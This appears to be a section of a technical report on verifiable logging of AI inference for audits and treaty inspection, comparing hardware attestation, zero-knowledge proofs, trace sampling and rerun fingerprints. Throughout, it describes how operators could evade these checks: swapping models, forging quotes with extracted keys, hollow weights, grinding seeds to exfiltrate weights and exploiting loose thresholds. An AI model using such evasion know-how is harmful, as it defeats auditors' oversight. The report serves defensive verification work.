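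The seed fixes the random choices a model makes as it picks each piece of text. If the operator can choose the seed, recording it does not prevent data theft. Someone who tries about 1,000 seeds for each answer can pick an answer that encodes 10 bits of stolen data, and every entry will still be accurate. Rinberg and colleagues therefore want a trusted source to supply the seed and bind it to the request, and a limit on retries that an auditor can check. A registry could help by recording abandoned attempts as well as finished answers.

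Batch size, the number of requests a chip processes together, can change how the chip rounds its arithmetic and occasionally which word the model outputs. An operator can record it as a single number or use software that gives the same result at any batch size, as EigenAI does.

Tool calls matter most for agents, which may search the web or move money between pieces of text. Rotzin's system, which builds on the inference-chain draft, adds one signed receipt before each tool call and another after it. It also signs the model's intermediate results for earlier parts of a conversation, which the server stores and reuses to avoid computing them again. If someone alters the stored results, the model in effect processes a different conversation from the one whose hash is in the entry. The server checks the signature before reusing the results and rejects the request if they don't match.

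The most serious omission for a treaty inspector is the amount of work. An inspector can't add up the chips' declared use from the inference-chain draft's entries, because an entry for a ten-word answer looks the same as one for a hundred-page report. There is a privacy argument for leaving the amount out. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, makes every record the same size because a record's length can reveal what it is about. A long record in a hospital's log, for example, may mean medical images or extensive clinical notes. A registry for treaty inspection could put the amount of work in a commitment and let the operator reveal only the total for each hour.

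### How large the registry would grow

A fleet of 200,000 AI chips might handle about 1.7 × 10^10 requests a day, roughly one per chip per second. The calculation below assumes an entry of 500 bytes, because no registry of this scale exists to measure.

The assumption is plausible but on the low side. In Kao's experience, 8 to 12 fields are enough for most clinical and pharmaceutical work. With 32 bytes per field and a 64-byte signature, an entry would take 320 to 448 bytes. But Kao also reports that a million stored records take a few gigabytes, or several thousand bytes each. Krishnan and colleagues expect 500 to 1,000 bytes for an intent-chain entry, which contains no proof.

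At 500 bytes, the registry grows by

1.7 × 10^10 × 500 bytes = 8.5 × 10^12 bytes, or 8.5 terabytes a day.

An inclusion proof in a tree of one day's entries needs 34 hashes, since log2(1.7 × 10^10) ≈ 34, and takes about 1.1 kilobytes. A tree covering a whole year would need 43 hashes per proof, or about 1.4 kilobytes. Proofs stay small at any realistic scale, and storage depends almost entirely on what the operator puts in each entry.

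| Contents of each entry | Size of entry | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and an ordinary signature | 500 bytes (assumed) | 8.5 TB | 3.1 PB |
| The same with a quantum-resistant signature | 3,745 bytes | 64 TB | 23 PB |
| The first row plus a 4-kilobyte hardware attestation | 4,500 bytes | 77 TB | 28 PB |
| The first row plus a 50-kilobyte STARK proof | 50,500 bytes | 859 TB | 313 PB |

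Rotzin uses a quantum-resistant signature, which takes 3,309 bytes. It gives the size of the finished receipt as 384 bytes, which can't include the signature. When streaming, the system makes a receipt for every generation step, so the signatures for a 500-step answer would total 1.65 megabytes, far more than the answer itself.

Attaching a 4-kilobyte attestation to each entry multiplies the total by nine. Krishnan and colleagues suggest reusing attestations for a while to save effort, but they also require each attestation to include a hash of the input and output, which a reused attestation can't do for a new answer. An operator could instead have each machine create a signing key inside its protected hardware and attest to that key once an hour. At eight chips per machine, the fleet's 25,000 machines would produce 2.4 gigabytes of attestations a day instead of 68 terabytes. The auditor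 would then have to trust that the key never left the machine.

In EigenAI's design, the registry also grows with the length of the text, because operators publish the encrypted request and answer. If the two averaged 4 kilobytes, they would add another 68 terabytes a day.

Even the smallest version of the registry takes a lot of bandwidth for outsiders to follow. Downloading 8.5 terabytes a day requires a constant 790 megabits per second, about three times what Valsorda's certificate log uses. Including an attestation in every entry raises that to 7 gigabits per second.

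The operator could keep the entries and publish only one root a minute. At 32 bytes each, the 1,440 daily roots would take up about 46 kilobytes, and a 64-byte signature on each would bring the total to about 138 kilobytes a day. Customers could still check their receipts against the published roots.

Publishing only roots weakens the outside checks. Outsiders could not recompute the root from the entries, which is how Cert Spotter found the damaged certificate log. The operator could also refuse to show an old entry or claim to have lost it. A sensible compromise would be to give full copies to a few auditors and publish only the roots to everyone else.

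### Logging before or after the answer goes out

An operator can wait until the entry is saved to disk before releasing an answer, or it can release the answer first and log it later in a batch. Batching is faster, but a crash before the batch is saved destroys the evidence of answers already released. Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that no design removes this trade-off.

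Beshane measured the difference on a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip. The test system applied a rule to each request, recorded the decision and returned a signed receipt. When it left the records in the operating system's memory to be written to disk later, it handled 27,193 requests a second with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for each record to reach the disk, it handled about 242 a second with a delay of 16 milliseconds. The receipt shows which method the system used, so its holder knows whether the record would have survived a crash.

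More processor threads didn't help, because each record had to wait for the one before it. With eight threads the system still handled about 243 requests a second, and the typical delay rose to 32 milliseconds.

Shiina and colleagues tested a stronger guarantee, in which several machines must agree on a record before the AI agent sends data outside. During ordinary agent tasks, each record took 43 milliseconds on their three-machine ledger. The ledger peaked at about 880 records a second. Raising the number of simultaneous writers from 64 to 256 barely increased throughput, but it raised the 95th-percentile delay from 153 to 399 milliseconds.

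The fleet of 200,000 chips would produce about 197,000 entries a second. Simple division gives an idea of the equipment it would need:

| Method | Typical delay | Records per second | Systems needed for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records left in memory (Beshane) | 0.14 ms | 27,193 | 8 |
| Each record written to disk first (Beshane) | 16 ms | 242 | About 810 |
| Three machines agree first (Shiina and colleagues) | 43 ms | 880 | About 224 ledgers |

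Waiting for the disk accounts for most of this overhead. The cryptography takes little computation. Kao's software created 280,000 signed records a second on one 16-core server, which is more than the whole fleet needs. An operator could collect entries for a few milliseconds, write them to disk together and then release all the answers at once. Beshane's tests wrote each record separately, so they probably overstate the overhead of a well-built system.

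Using hundreds of ledgers is reasonable if each customer only wants to check their own records, and Shiina and colleagues suggest giving each client organisation its own ledger. But a treaty inspector needs a total for the whole fleet, and would have to make sure the operator had declared every ledger.

Building the Merkle tree can wait. Beshane's system took 97 milliseconds to build and sign a tree of 100,000 records, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of records. The fleet's entries for one minute, about 11.8 million, would take one such computer about 11 seconds. Restarting after a crash is slower, since reading and checking 100,000 records took almost a second. At that rate, a single computer would need 45 hours to check a day's entries, so the operator should divide the log into sealed sections and recheck only the newest after a crash.

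Batching also lets a dishonest operator drop or change entries without contradicting anything public until it publishes the root. With one root a minute, this applies to as many as 11.8 million answers at a time. If each customer immediately gets a signed receipt, the operator risks being caught if it changes those entries, but it can still change entries for runs that nobody outside saw. Kao recommends using batches for routine records and anchoring high-stakes ones individually, by publishing each record's hash in an outside log. Batching cuts the cost of anchoring by a factor of 10 to 100.

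A chatbot could avoid most of the delay by using the two-part record of the Open Inference Market. The bank could log the model, the settings and a commitment to the prompt as soon as the question arrives. The disk would finish writing this entry while the model was still answering, so the customer wouldn't notice. The bank can't compute the output hash until the model has produced the last word, but it could hold back the final sentence for the 16 or 43 milliseconds that the second entry takes. If the bank then dropped the second entry, the first would still show that a run had started.

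The operator also needs a rule for when the log fails. Krishnan and colleagues recommend that finance and healthcare systems stop, and that lower-risk services keep running and record the gap. Beshane's system stops after any failed write, because a skipped number in the sequence would look the same as a deleted record.

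## Can hardware or a cryptographic proof tie an entry to the model that ran?

The bank can log the fingerprint of its well-tested model, 9f3c…e1, even though a model a tenth of the size answered the mortgage question. The log will preserve the false entry with a valid signature and a working inclusion proof. Krishnan and colleagues call this substitution "Model Masquerading". They also list variants, such as altering the weights while keeping the model's name, or attaching valid evidence from an old run to a new answer.

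The bank's own signature can't prove which model ran, so the entry needs other evidence. Hardware can sign a statement of what the machine was running, or the bank can supply a mathematical proof that the answer was computed with the model's weights.

### From boot to signed quote

A TEE encrypts a computation's memory with keys that the machine's owner doesn't have. For a large model the protection has to span an ordinary processor and a graphics chip. *EnclaveX* (2026) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describe how this works with Intel's TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing mode:

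1. The protected machine starts, and the hardware hashes the software as it loads. These hashes are called measurements.
2. The graphics chip starts in its own protected state and produces a signed report that it is a genuine Nvidia chip in that mode.
3. The protected machine obtains a report of its measurements from the processor. The report also has a short field that the software inside can fill.
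4. A separate signing program, the Quoting Enclave, signs the report. The signed version is called a quote.
5. The auditor checks the quote's signature against Intel's certificates, confirms that Intel has not revoked them, and compares the measurements with the values expected for that software. The auditor checks Nvidia's report in the same way.

So far the auditor knows which software started, but that software may load any weights file on the disk. The measurements would be the same for the large model and the small one, and for every answer that day.

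The hash of the weights and the hashes of the prompt and answer therefore have to go into the field that the software fills, before the hardware signs it. In *KNOX* (2026), the software hashes the weights once per run and each prompt and answer as they occur, and the signature covers all three together with the graphics chip's report. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds the system prompt, which the entry formats in the previous section left out. It also adds a random number from the auditor, called a nonce, so that the operator can't reuse an old quote. For the mortgage answer, the field might contain

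HASH(weights hash || system prompt hash || prompt hash || answer hash || nonce)

Some designs leave the weights out of this field. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the hardware signs a nonce and the hashes of the prompt and answer. The design identifies the model through a public list of approved software measurements, which works only if the approved software refuses to load any other weights. The inference-chain draft has the same weakness. Its auditor checks that the quote covers the input and output, but the model fingerprint is in a part of the entry that needs only the operator's signature. A registry could close this gap by requiring the quote to include the hash of the weights.

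Hashing hundreds of gigabytes of weights for every answer would take too long, so the software hashes them at startup and relies on the isolation to keep them unchanged afterwards. Older chips isolate them less well. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 does not protect its own memory or the direct links between several H100s, while the later B100 encrypts both.

The protection slows the model only a little. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead below 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. The overhead also depends on how busy the chip is. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites a loss of 2.9% on an H100 handling 64 requests at once and 15.4% on one handling a single request. Few people use such services yet. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens (pieces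 of text) that pass each day through OpenRouter, a large reseller. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference of this kind.

### When the suspect owns the machine

An auditor who accepts a quote trusts Intel and Nvidia to guard their signing keys, build chips that isolate the computation, and revoke certificates when they find a flaw. The auditor also has to trust whoever reviewed the measured software. In the attack on NEAR AI, for example, the vulnerable software could match its published hash and still let an intruder in.

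Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge attacks on the hardware but place them "outside the typical threat model", since they require physical access. That is reasonable for a company that rents a protected machine from a cloud provider and worries about other tenants, but much less so for an inference registry, where the party under suspicion may own the data center and have physical access to the hardware.

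Physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026 make this a practical problem. In the most damaging kind, someone with access to the machine taps the connection between the processor and its memory and recovers a key that signs quotes. A bank with such a key could sign a quote for any weights hash on a computer that had never held the model. The quote would look valid to the auditor but would be no better evidence than the bank's own signature.

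Quotes remain useful against people who can't touch the hardware, such as a remote intruder or a reseller that rents its machines from someone else. The log limits the damage from a stolen key. If the bank extracts the key in June, it can't add a forged entry to the March records, because the witnesses already hold the March checkpoints. But the auditor may never learn when the theft happened. An operator that owns its machines could let outsiders seal and watch them, or place them in another company's data centre. Rival governments would probably want their own inspectors on site in any case, since one of them may have legal power over the chip maker.

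### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on the machine. Krishnan and colleagues state the claim in one line, which in ordinary notation is:

There exist weights W such that HASH(W) = model fingerprint and F(W, x) = y.

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and F is the procedure for running a model of this design. The auditor can check the proof without seeing W or owning special hardware.

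The auditor can use random checks to verify the computation without repeating all of it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the bank claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Computing A × B takes 4,096³ ≈ 6.9 × 10^10 multiplications of single numbers. The auditor can instead pick a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes 3 × 4,096² ≈ 5 × 10^7 multiplications, about 1,400 times fewer. If the arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, so only remainders after division by p count, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p.

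Many proof systems for AI models use a more elaborate method of this kind called sumcheck. The prover starts from the answer and reduces a claim about each layer to a claim about the layer before it, until it reaches the prompt. A Merkle tree fixes the weights and intermediate values beforehand, so the prover can't adjust them to suit the random numbers. The random numbers come from hashing the proof so far, so the auditor doesn't have to be present and anyone can check the proof years later.

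*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes two difficulties in doing this for a real model. The first is that ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds as it goes, so the result can change with the order of additions. A proof needs an exact function, so the system replaces the model with a version that uses only integers. The second is that the proof works modulo a prime p, so a false value that differs from the true one by exactly p would look correct. *Sable* uses p = 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, about 2.13 billion, because such numbers fit a chip's native arithmetic. To rule out these false values, the system also has to prove bounds on the numbers at each step.

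The auditor still has to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it. According to Solberg, the protocol used by FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, has been proved secure in the proof checker Lean, but the programs that run it have only been tested.

### How large a model can one prove?

The inference-chain draft's limit of about 100 million parameters was already out of date when the draft appeared in March 2026. Song reports that in 2024 a system called zkLLM proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in 803 seconds on one graphics chip. The draft's figure better fits ZKML, an older approach that translates a model into a general-purpose proof system and took 3,652 seconds to prove a run of an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

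There is some dispute about how much zkLLM covered. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) say in *DeepProve* that it handled only particular components of inference, and they present DeepProve as the first efficient system to verify a complete reply, including every generated token. They tested it on GPT-2 and Gemma 3, both much smaller than the models that companies sell access to. If the standard is verifying a complete reply, the draft's limit was closer to correct in March.

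By any standard, it was superseded before the end of the year. In August, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* covered early results from the Attestable system for a 31-billion-parameter model. *Sable* and FlashProve followed in November.

| System | Model | Speed | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 s for one run | 183 kB for the 7-billion version |
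| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 s to check |
| Attestable, early version | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 to 77 tokens a second on one H100 | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB; under 0.7 s to check |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s on one RTX PRO 6000 | 134.8 MiB; 19 s to check |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens a second on one H100 | 18.8 MB |

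The speeds are not directly comparable. Llama 4 Maverick uses only 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, so proving its output takes less computation than its size suggests. Longer texts also take less time per token because some of the work is fixed. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran DeepProve's software on 32 processor threads and needed 104 seconds for 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2. Going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8.

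The systems also prove different things. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a sequence of 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but it uses a looser standard and doesn't check where the reply ended. If the model wrote "Yes, provided you clear your other debts" and the bank recorded only "Yes", the proof would still pass. A *Sable* proof covers every generated token, the stopping point and any random choices, so it is much better suited to a dispute over an answer.

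But each *Sable* proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them entirely. *Sable* therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment to a model can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. At 24 requests per batch, the fleet of 200,000 chips from the previous section would reach that limit in 84 seconds.

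That fleet couldn't prove every inference anyway, because it would need more than 14 million extra chips at the overhead Song gives for FlashProve, which is about 72 times. The proofs would add about 320 petabytes to the registry every day, compared with 8.5 terabytes for plain entries.

Proving answers on demand is far more practical. The bank's entry already fixes the model, the prompt and the answer, so the bank can wait to produce a proof until a customer complains. Solberg puts the cost of a *Sable* proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, which is trivial compared with the value of a disputed mortgage. The bank would have to keep the prompt, the weights and the random seed until the period for complaints ended.

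The proof covers the integer version of the model, which sometimes produces different text from the original. Solberg found that *Sable*'s version of Qwen2.5 chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If the differences were independent, a ten-token answer would match only 0.863^10 ≈ 23% of the time. An honest bank that served the original and later tried to prove its answers with the integer version would look guilty in most cases.

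The bank would need to serve the integer version from the start and enter that version's fingerprint in the registry. Solberg's engine for serving it is as fast as a common 8-bit version when handling one request at a time, and generates text at 79% of that version's speed with 32 requests. The integer version also predicts text somewhat less well than the original, so customers would get slightly worse answers in exchange for the proof.

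In Chan and colleagues' scheme, every run gets a hardware quote, and fewer than 1% of runs, chosen at random, also get a zero-knowledge proof, so an operator who has stolen a signing key could still be caught. At today's overheads, proving a run costs 72 times as much as serving it, so proving 1% of runs adds 72% to the computing bill. Proving one in a thousand adds about 7%, which an operator might accept.

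### Opening a few random paths

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, avoid proving the whole computation. Their protocol uses the execution trace, which is the list of all the intermediate values that the model computes between prompt and answer. In a registry it would work like this:

1. The operator runs the model, builds a Merkle tree over the trace and puts the root in the entry.
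2. Once the entry is in the log, the auditor picks a few random paths that lead from the answer back through the layers to the prompt.
3. The operator reveals the values and weights along those paths, with an inclusion proof for each.
4. The auditor recomputes each step on the paths and compares the results.

The paths must be chosen after the witnesses have countersigned the checkpoint, because an operator who knew them beforehand could compute those honestly and invent the rest. Letting the operator derive the paths from its own hashes is also risky, because it can retry until it gets a convenient selection. Song notes that one retry takes 12.5 milliseconds in *Seal, then sample*, another system that proves only a sample of the work. The random choice should therefore come from a source the operator doesn't control.

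Anchuri and colleagues' method is much faster than zkLLM. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, and the auditor took about 12 milliseconds to check the opened paths. They measured 388 seconds of proving time for zkLLM on the same model. Their proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

Unlike a full proof, this method gives the auditor no guarantee about the parts of the trace off the chosen paths. A single wrong multiplication makes a full proof fail, except with negligible probability. An operator who alters a small part of the trace will usually escape any one path check, although repeated checks make it harder to keep escaping.

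The protocol's security also depends on the observation that neural networks which behave differently leave clearly different traces. Anchuri and colleagues tried three ways of building a false trace, including adjusting the values gradually until they fitted, and none escaped detection. This is good evidence that the protocol can detect those three methods, but another method might succeed. The argument for security is probably weakest when two models are nearly the same, such as a model before and after a small adjustment to its safety training. The opened paths also reveal some of the weights, which a company with a secret model would not want to show to every customer.

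*FlashProve-Next*, by the independent researcher Song, samples the computation without revealing the weights. It works with the floating-point model that the company actually serves, and allows for rounding. But its default thresholds are so loose that an operator can skip just under half of the computation in every response, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and the proof will always pass.

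Song chose these thresholds to catch an operator who switches the whole response to a cheaper model, and they should do that well. But they don't protect the wording of an answer, so the bank could change "No" to "Yes" in a twenty-word reply without coming near the limit. Lowering the threshold to a tenth multiplies the proving work by about 6.6 and would still allow that change.

### A fingerprint is the name of a file

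Suppose the bank supplies a complete proof. The proof shows the auditor that a file with the hash 9f3c…e1, run on this prompt, gives this answer, but not that the file is the model the bank advertised. The entry also has a field for the model's ordinary name, which the bank fills in itself.

For a model with public weights, anyone can tie an entry to the model by downloading the file and computing its fingerprint. *Sable*'s conversion to integers always gives the same result from the same file, so an outsider can repeat that step too. The model in FlashProve's tests involves more steps. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a third party compressed its weights to 4 bits, and FlashProve then converted that version to integers. Its most likely next token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Somebody has to vouch for each conversion before a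 customer can call the result Llama 4 Maverick.

When the weights are secret, outsiders depend on the maker to publish a signed list that matches model fingerprints to model names. If the maker lists the wrong file, every later proof will be valid but misleading.

A fingerprint doesn't show how much computation the model does either. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, construct weights that have the nominal size of a large model but a structure that lets the operator skip most of the computation. The operator can produce a valid proof while doing only the work of a much smaller model. Krishnan and colleagues assume that nobody can produce a valid proof "without performing the actual computation", which is wrong for weights like these. A customer is safe from this attack if the fingerprint matches a file that someone trustworthy has examined. But a treaty inspector who estimated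 chip use from a secret model's declared size could be badly misled.

A registry entry for an individual answer doesn't contain evidence about how the model was trained, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops zero-knowledge proofs of training and tests them on models with up to 13 billion parameters. In a test on 512 tokens, the main proving work took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, depending on model size. A registry could link such a proof to a fingerprint.

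If a laboratory tests the bank's model for safety, it should hash the weights itself during the test and sign a statement of the hash and the results. The bank could register that statement in the same log, where an auditor could match it to the mortgage entry. The laboratory would have to test the exact version that the bank serves, since converting a model's weights to integers changes its hash and some of its answers.

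## Can auditors check entries by running the model again?

An auditor who has the model's weights may not need hardware quotes or proofs. The auditor can run the model on the prompt from the mortgage case and check whether it gives the same answer. This seems to be a complete test if the bank's entry fixes the seed and settings as well as the prompt.

An honest bank would often fail a check that requires a second run of the model to give the same answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times on the same software and gave 80 different answers. The experimenters had set the model to pick the most likely token every time, so random choice did not cause the differences.

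### Why the same run can give different text

The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 each time. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up. A common number format for language models, bf16, is even less precise than this example, keeping between two and three significant digits.

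The order of the additions depends on things that neither the bank nor the customer chooses. These include the type of chip, the driver version, how the operator splits the model across several chips, and the batch size, which changes with the number of people using the service. In models that send each token to only a few specialised parts of the network, the other requests in a batch can also affect which parts process a token.

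These rounding differences usually don't change the output, because one token scores well above the rest. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Comparing output hashes therefore fails, because the auditor can't tell whether a mismatch comes from a rounding difference or a different model. The problem is worse for long answers. If two honest runs had a 99.5% chance of agreeing on each token, independently of the others, a 500-token answer would match in full only about 8% of the time.

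The operator can remove the variation, or the auditor can measure how much an answer differs from what the model should have produced and allow for some rounding error.

### Making every run identical

EigenAI removes the variation by fixing the chip type, driver and software, and by using custom code that always adds numbers in the same order. Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two machines with Nvidia H100 chips, and the hashes matched in all 10,000 runs. They report that the custom code does matrix multiplications at 95 to 98% of the speed of Nvidia's standard library, though the slowdown of the whole service may differ.

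None of the hashes from an A100 matched those from an H100, although the models' scores differed by only about one part in ten million. The hashes covered those scores as well as the text, so the mismatches don't show that the wording changed, but the auditor still needs the same type of chip as the operator. Faulty memory also caused mismatches during testing until the team switched on error correction, so a failed comparison isn't always a sign of fraud.

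A challenge to an EigenAI answer works like this:

1. Someone challenges the answer within a fixed period after the operator publishes it.
2. The system picks a committee of verifiers, who have all put up money that they can lose. Those with more at stake are more likely to be picked.
3. Each verifier starts the approved software in a TEE. Several parties hold shares of the decryption key and release them only to such a TEE.
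4. The verifiers rerun the request and vote on whether every byte matches. If fewer than two thirds vote yes, the operator loses its deposit.

Alves and colleagues write that one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but the committee decides the outcome by vote. Dishonest verifiers with just over a third of the votes could also punish an honest operator. In a cheaper "light audit," a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun an answer, and no one loses money.

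If running the model again produces exactly the same output, the output hash in the entry is enough to check the answer. But an operator with a mixture of chips would need a matching set of verifiers for each type, and most operators choose their software for speed rather than reproducibility.

### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, let the operator keep its usual hardware and software. Their method compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to each token. Rounding disturbs small activations much more than large ones, so the method uses only the largest:

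1. After every 32 new tokens, the operator takes the activations of the model's last layer and picks the 128 largest in magnitude. In Llama 3.1 8B, this layer has 4,096.
2. The operator fits a polynomial through 128 points, each pairing the position of an activation with its value. The polynomial's 128 coefficients take 2 bytes each. With 2 more bytes for the modulus used in the arithmetic, the fingerprint is 258 bytes. Listing the positions and values separately would take 768.
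3. The auditor feeds the prompt and the logged answer into the model together. The model can process all the tokens in one pass, called prefill, which is several times faster than generating them one by one.
4. The auditor finds the 128 largest activations in this new run, uses the polynomial to look up the operator's values at those positions, and compares the two sets.

Each value has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives the finer digits. For models in bf16, the fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, among values whose exponents match, the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 steps or a median of more than 8.

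Ong and colleagues tested honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B on two types of chip and with several versions of the software. At most 28 exponents differed in these runs, compared with at least 67 when the researchers secretly added instructions to the prompt and at least 125 when they used a different model. The check classified every run correctly.

This margin is wide, but the researchers chose the thresholds after studying the errors in some of these same tests, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. They also expect small edits to a prompt or slight retraining of a model to be much harder to detect. The margin was small when the operator used quantization, a common way to save money, to run the model with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

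Karvonen and colleagues propose a more sensitive fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. The operator and the auditor use a shared random seed to compress all of a layer's activations into a few numbers, then measure the distance between their results. With Qwen3-30B, this separated a 4-bit version from the 16-bit original almost perfectly after two tokens, so an auditor could use it to check an answer as short as the bank's.

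A registry could hold these fingerprints, but they would take up most of its space. For an answer of 512 tokens, the TOPLOC fingerprints take 16 × 258 = 4,128 bytes. If every answer were that long, fingerprints from the fleet of 200,000 chips would add 70 terabytes a day to a registry that otherwise grows by 8.5 terabytes a day. It would be better to put a 32-byte hash of the fingerprints in the entry and have the operator keep the fingerprints. In an audit, the operator would hand them over, and the auditor would check them against the hash before comparing the numbers.

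### Consistent with the model, but not written by it

Rinberg and colleagues object that activation fingerprints show only that a text is consistent with a run of the model, not that the model wrote it. The bank could have a small model write "Yes, on our five-year fixed rate", or have an employee type it. The bank could then feed the question and that answer through the large model in a single pass and log the activations. The auditor would run the same pass and get the same numbers.

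Ong and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Karvonen and colleagues reply that cheating in this way saves little, because the operator still has to run the large model over the whole text. But by their own figures, a model processes text in a single pass three to five times as fast as it generates text, so an operator that generated answers with a very small model and then fingerprinted them with the large one might need only a quarter of the large model's usual computing time. Their argument is also irrelevant to a bank that wants a particular answer, since one extra pass costs almost nothing compared with a mortgage.

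### Checking each choice with a shared seed

To show that the model chose the words, the auditor also has to check the choices. Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, uses the seed to check them.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. Many serving programs then add random noise to each score and pick the token with the highest total. The noise comes from the seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can regenerate it exactly. The test has five steps:

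1. The operator records the seed and the settings, and serves the answer as usual.
2. The auditor runs the prompt and the logged answer through the model in one pass, which gives the scores at every position.
3. The auditor regenerates the noise and computes, for each token, total = score + temperature × noise.
4. At each position, the auditor subtracts the logged token's total from the highest total. The gap is zero if the logged token is the one the auditor would have picked. The auditor caps very large gaps so that a single one can't dominate.
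5. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range from honest runs.

Suppose the bank logged "Yes" as the first word of its answer. With a temperature of 1 and invented scores, the auditor might find this:

| Token | Score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6.10 | 0.42 | 6.52 |
| No | 5.90 | 1.37 | 7.27 |

The auditor would have picked "No", and the gap is 0.75. But this doesn't prove that the bank changed the word, because honest runs can also produce large gaps. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, but about 1% had a gap of 0.61 or more in one set-up of Qwen3-30B on A100 chips. Using a version of the same test, Rinberg and colleagues found that about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens got the worst possible suspicion score. If those tokens were spread at random, 39% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least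 one.

That is why Karvonen and colleagues average over many tokens. The table below gives their results for Qwen3-30B, with honest runs from several types of set-up. Each figure is the chance that a batch from the altered set-up scores worse than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the "8-bit cache" column, the operator stores the model's cached data on earlier text less precisely to save memory.

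| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

With false alarms limited to at most 1% of honest batches, the test detected the 4-bit weights and the wrong seed perfectly from 1,000 tokens, and the 8-bit cache from 10,000. It missed the small change in temperature, however many tokens it used, unless the auditor used the same chips and software as the operator. In that case, it detected the change within a few thousand tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, mixing the set-ups made almost no difference.

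The mortgage answer has about ten tokens, so Token-DiFR could hardly distinguish the bank's real model from a 4-bit copy on that answer alone. The auditor would have to pool it with a few dozen other answers. Pooling works well if the bank uses the 4-bit copy for everyone, but it would hide a single "No" that someone changed to "Yes". For one disputed answer, identical runs or a complete proof are much better.

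The shared seed makes the test hard to cheat. An auditor without the seed could check only whether the text is likely, on average, under the model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average matched the original model's, but Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the 4-bit model.

Rinberg and colleagues have used the test to limit theft of a model's weights through its answers. An isolated server reruns a random sample of the company's traffic, using a log of prompts, answers and seeds. They assume nobody can alter this log, which an inference registry could supply. For Qwen3-30B, they estimate that a thief avoiding detection could hide data in less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

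The tests covered only ordinary generation by models of up to 30 billion parameters. Many services speed up generation by having a small model propose tokens that the large one accepts or replaces. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a version of the check for these services that would also have the operator record how it arrived at each token, but they haven't tested it.

### When the weights have to stay secret

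All of these checks require the auditor to run the model. *IMMACULATE* (February 2026) instead has the provider do the rerun and prove the result. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, sends prompts, and requests an audit only after receiving the answer and the commitment to the model's scores. The provider then reruns the model at high precision, using the same tokens as the original answer, and compares the new scores with the committed ones. The auditor learns the size of the differences without seeing the weights.

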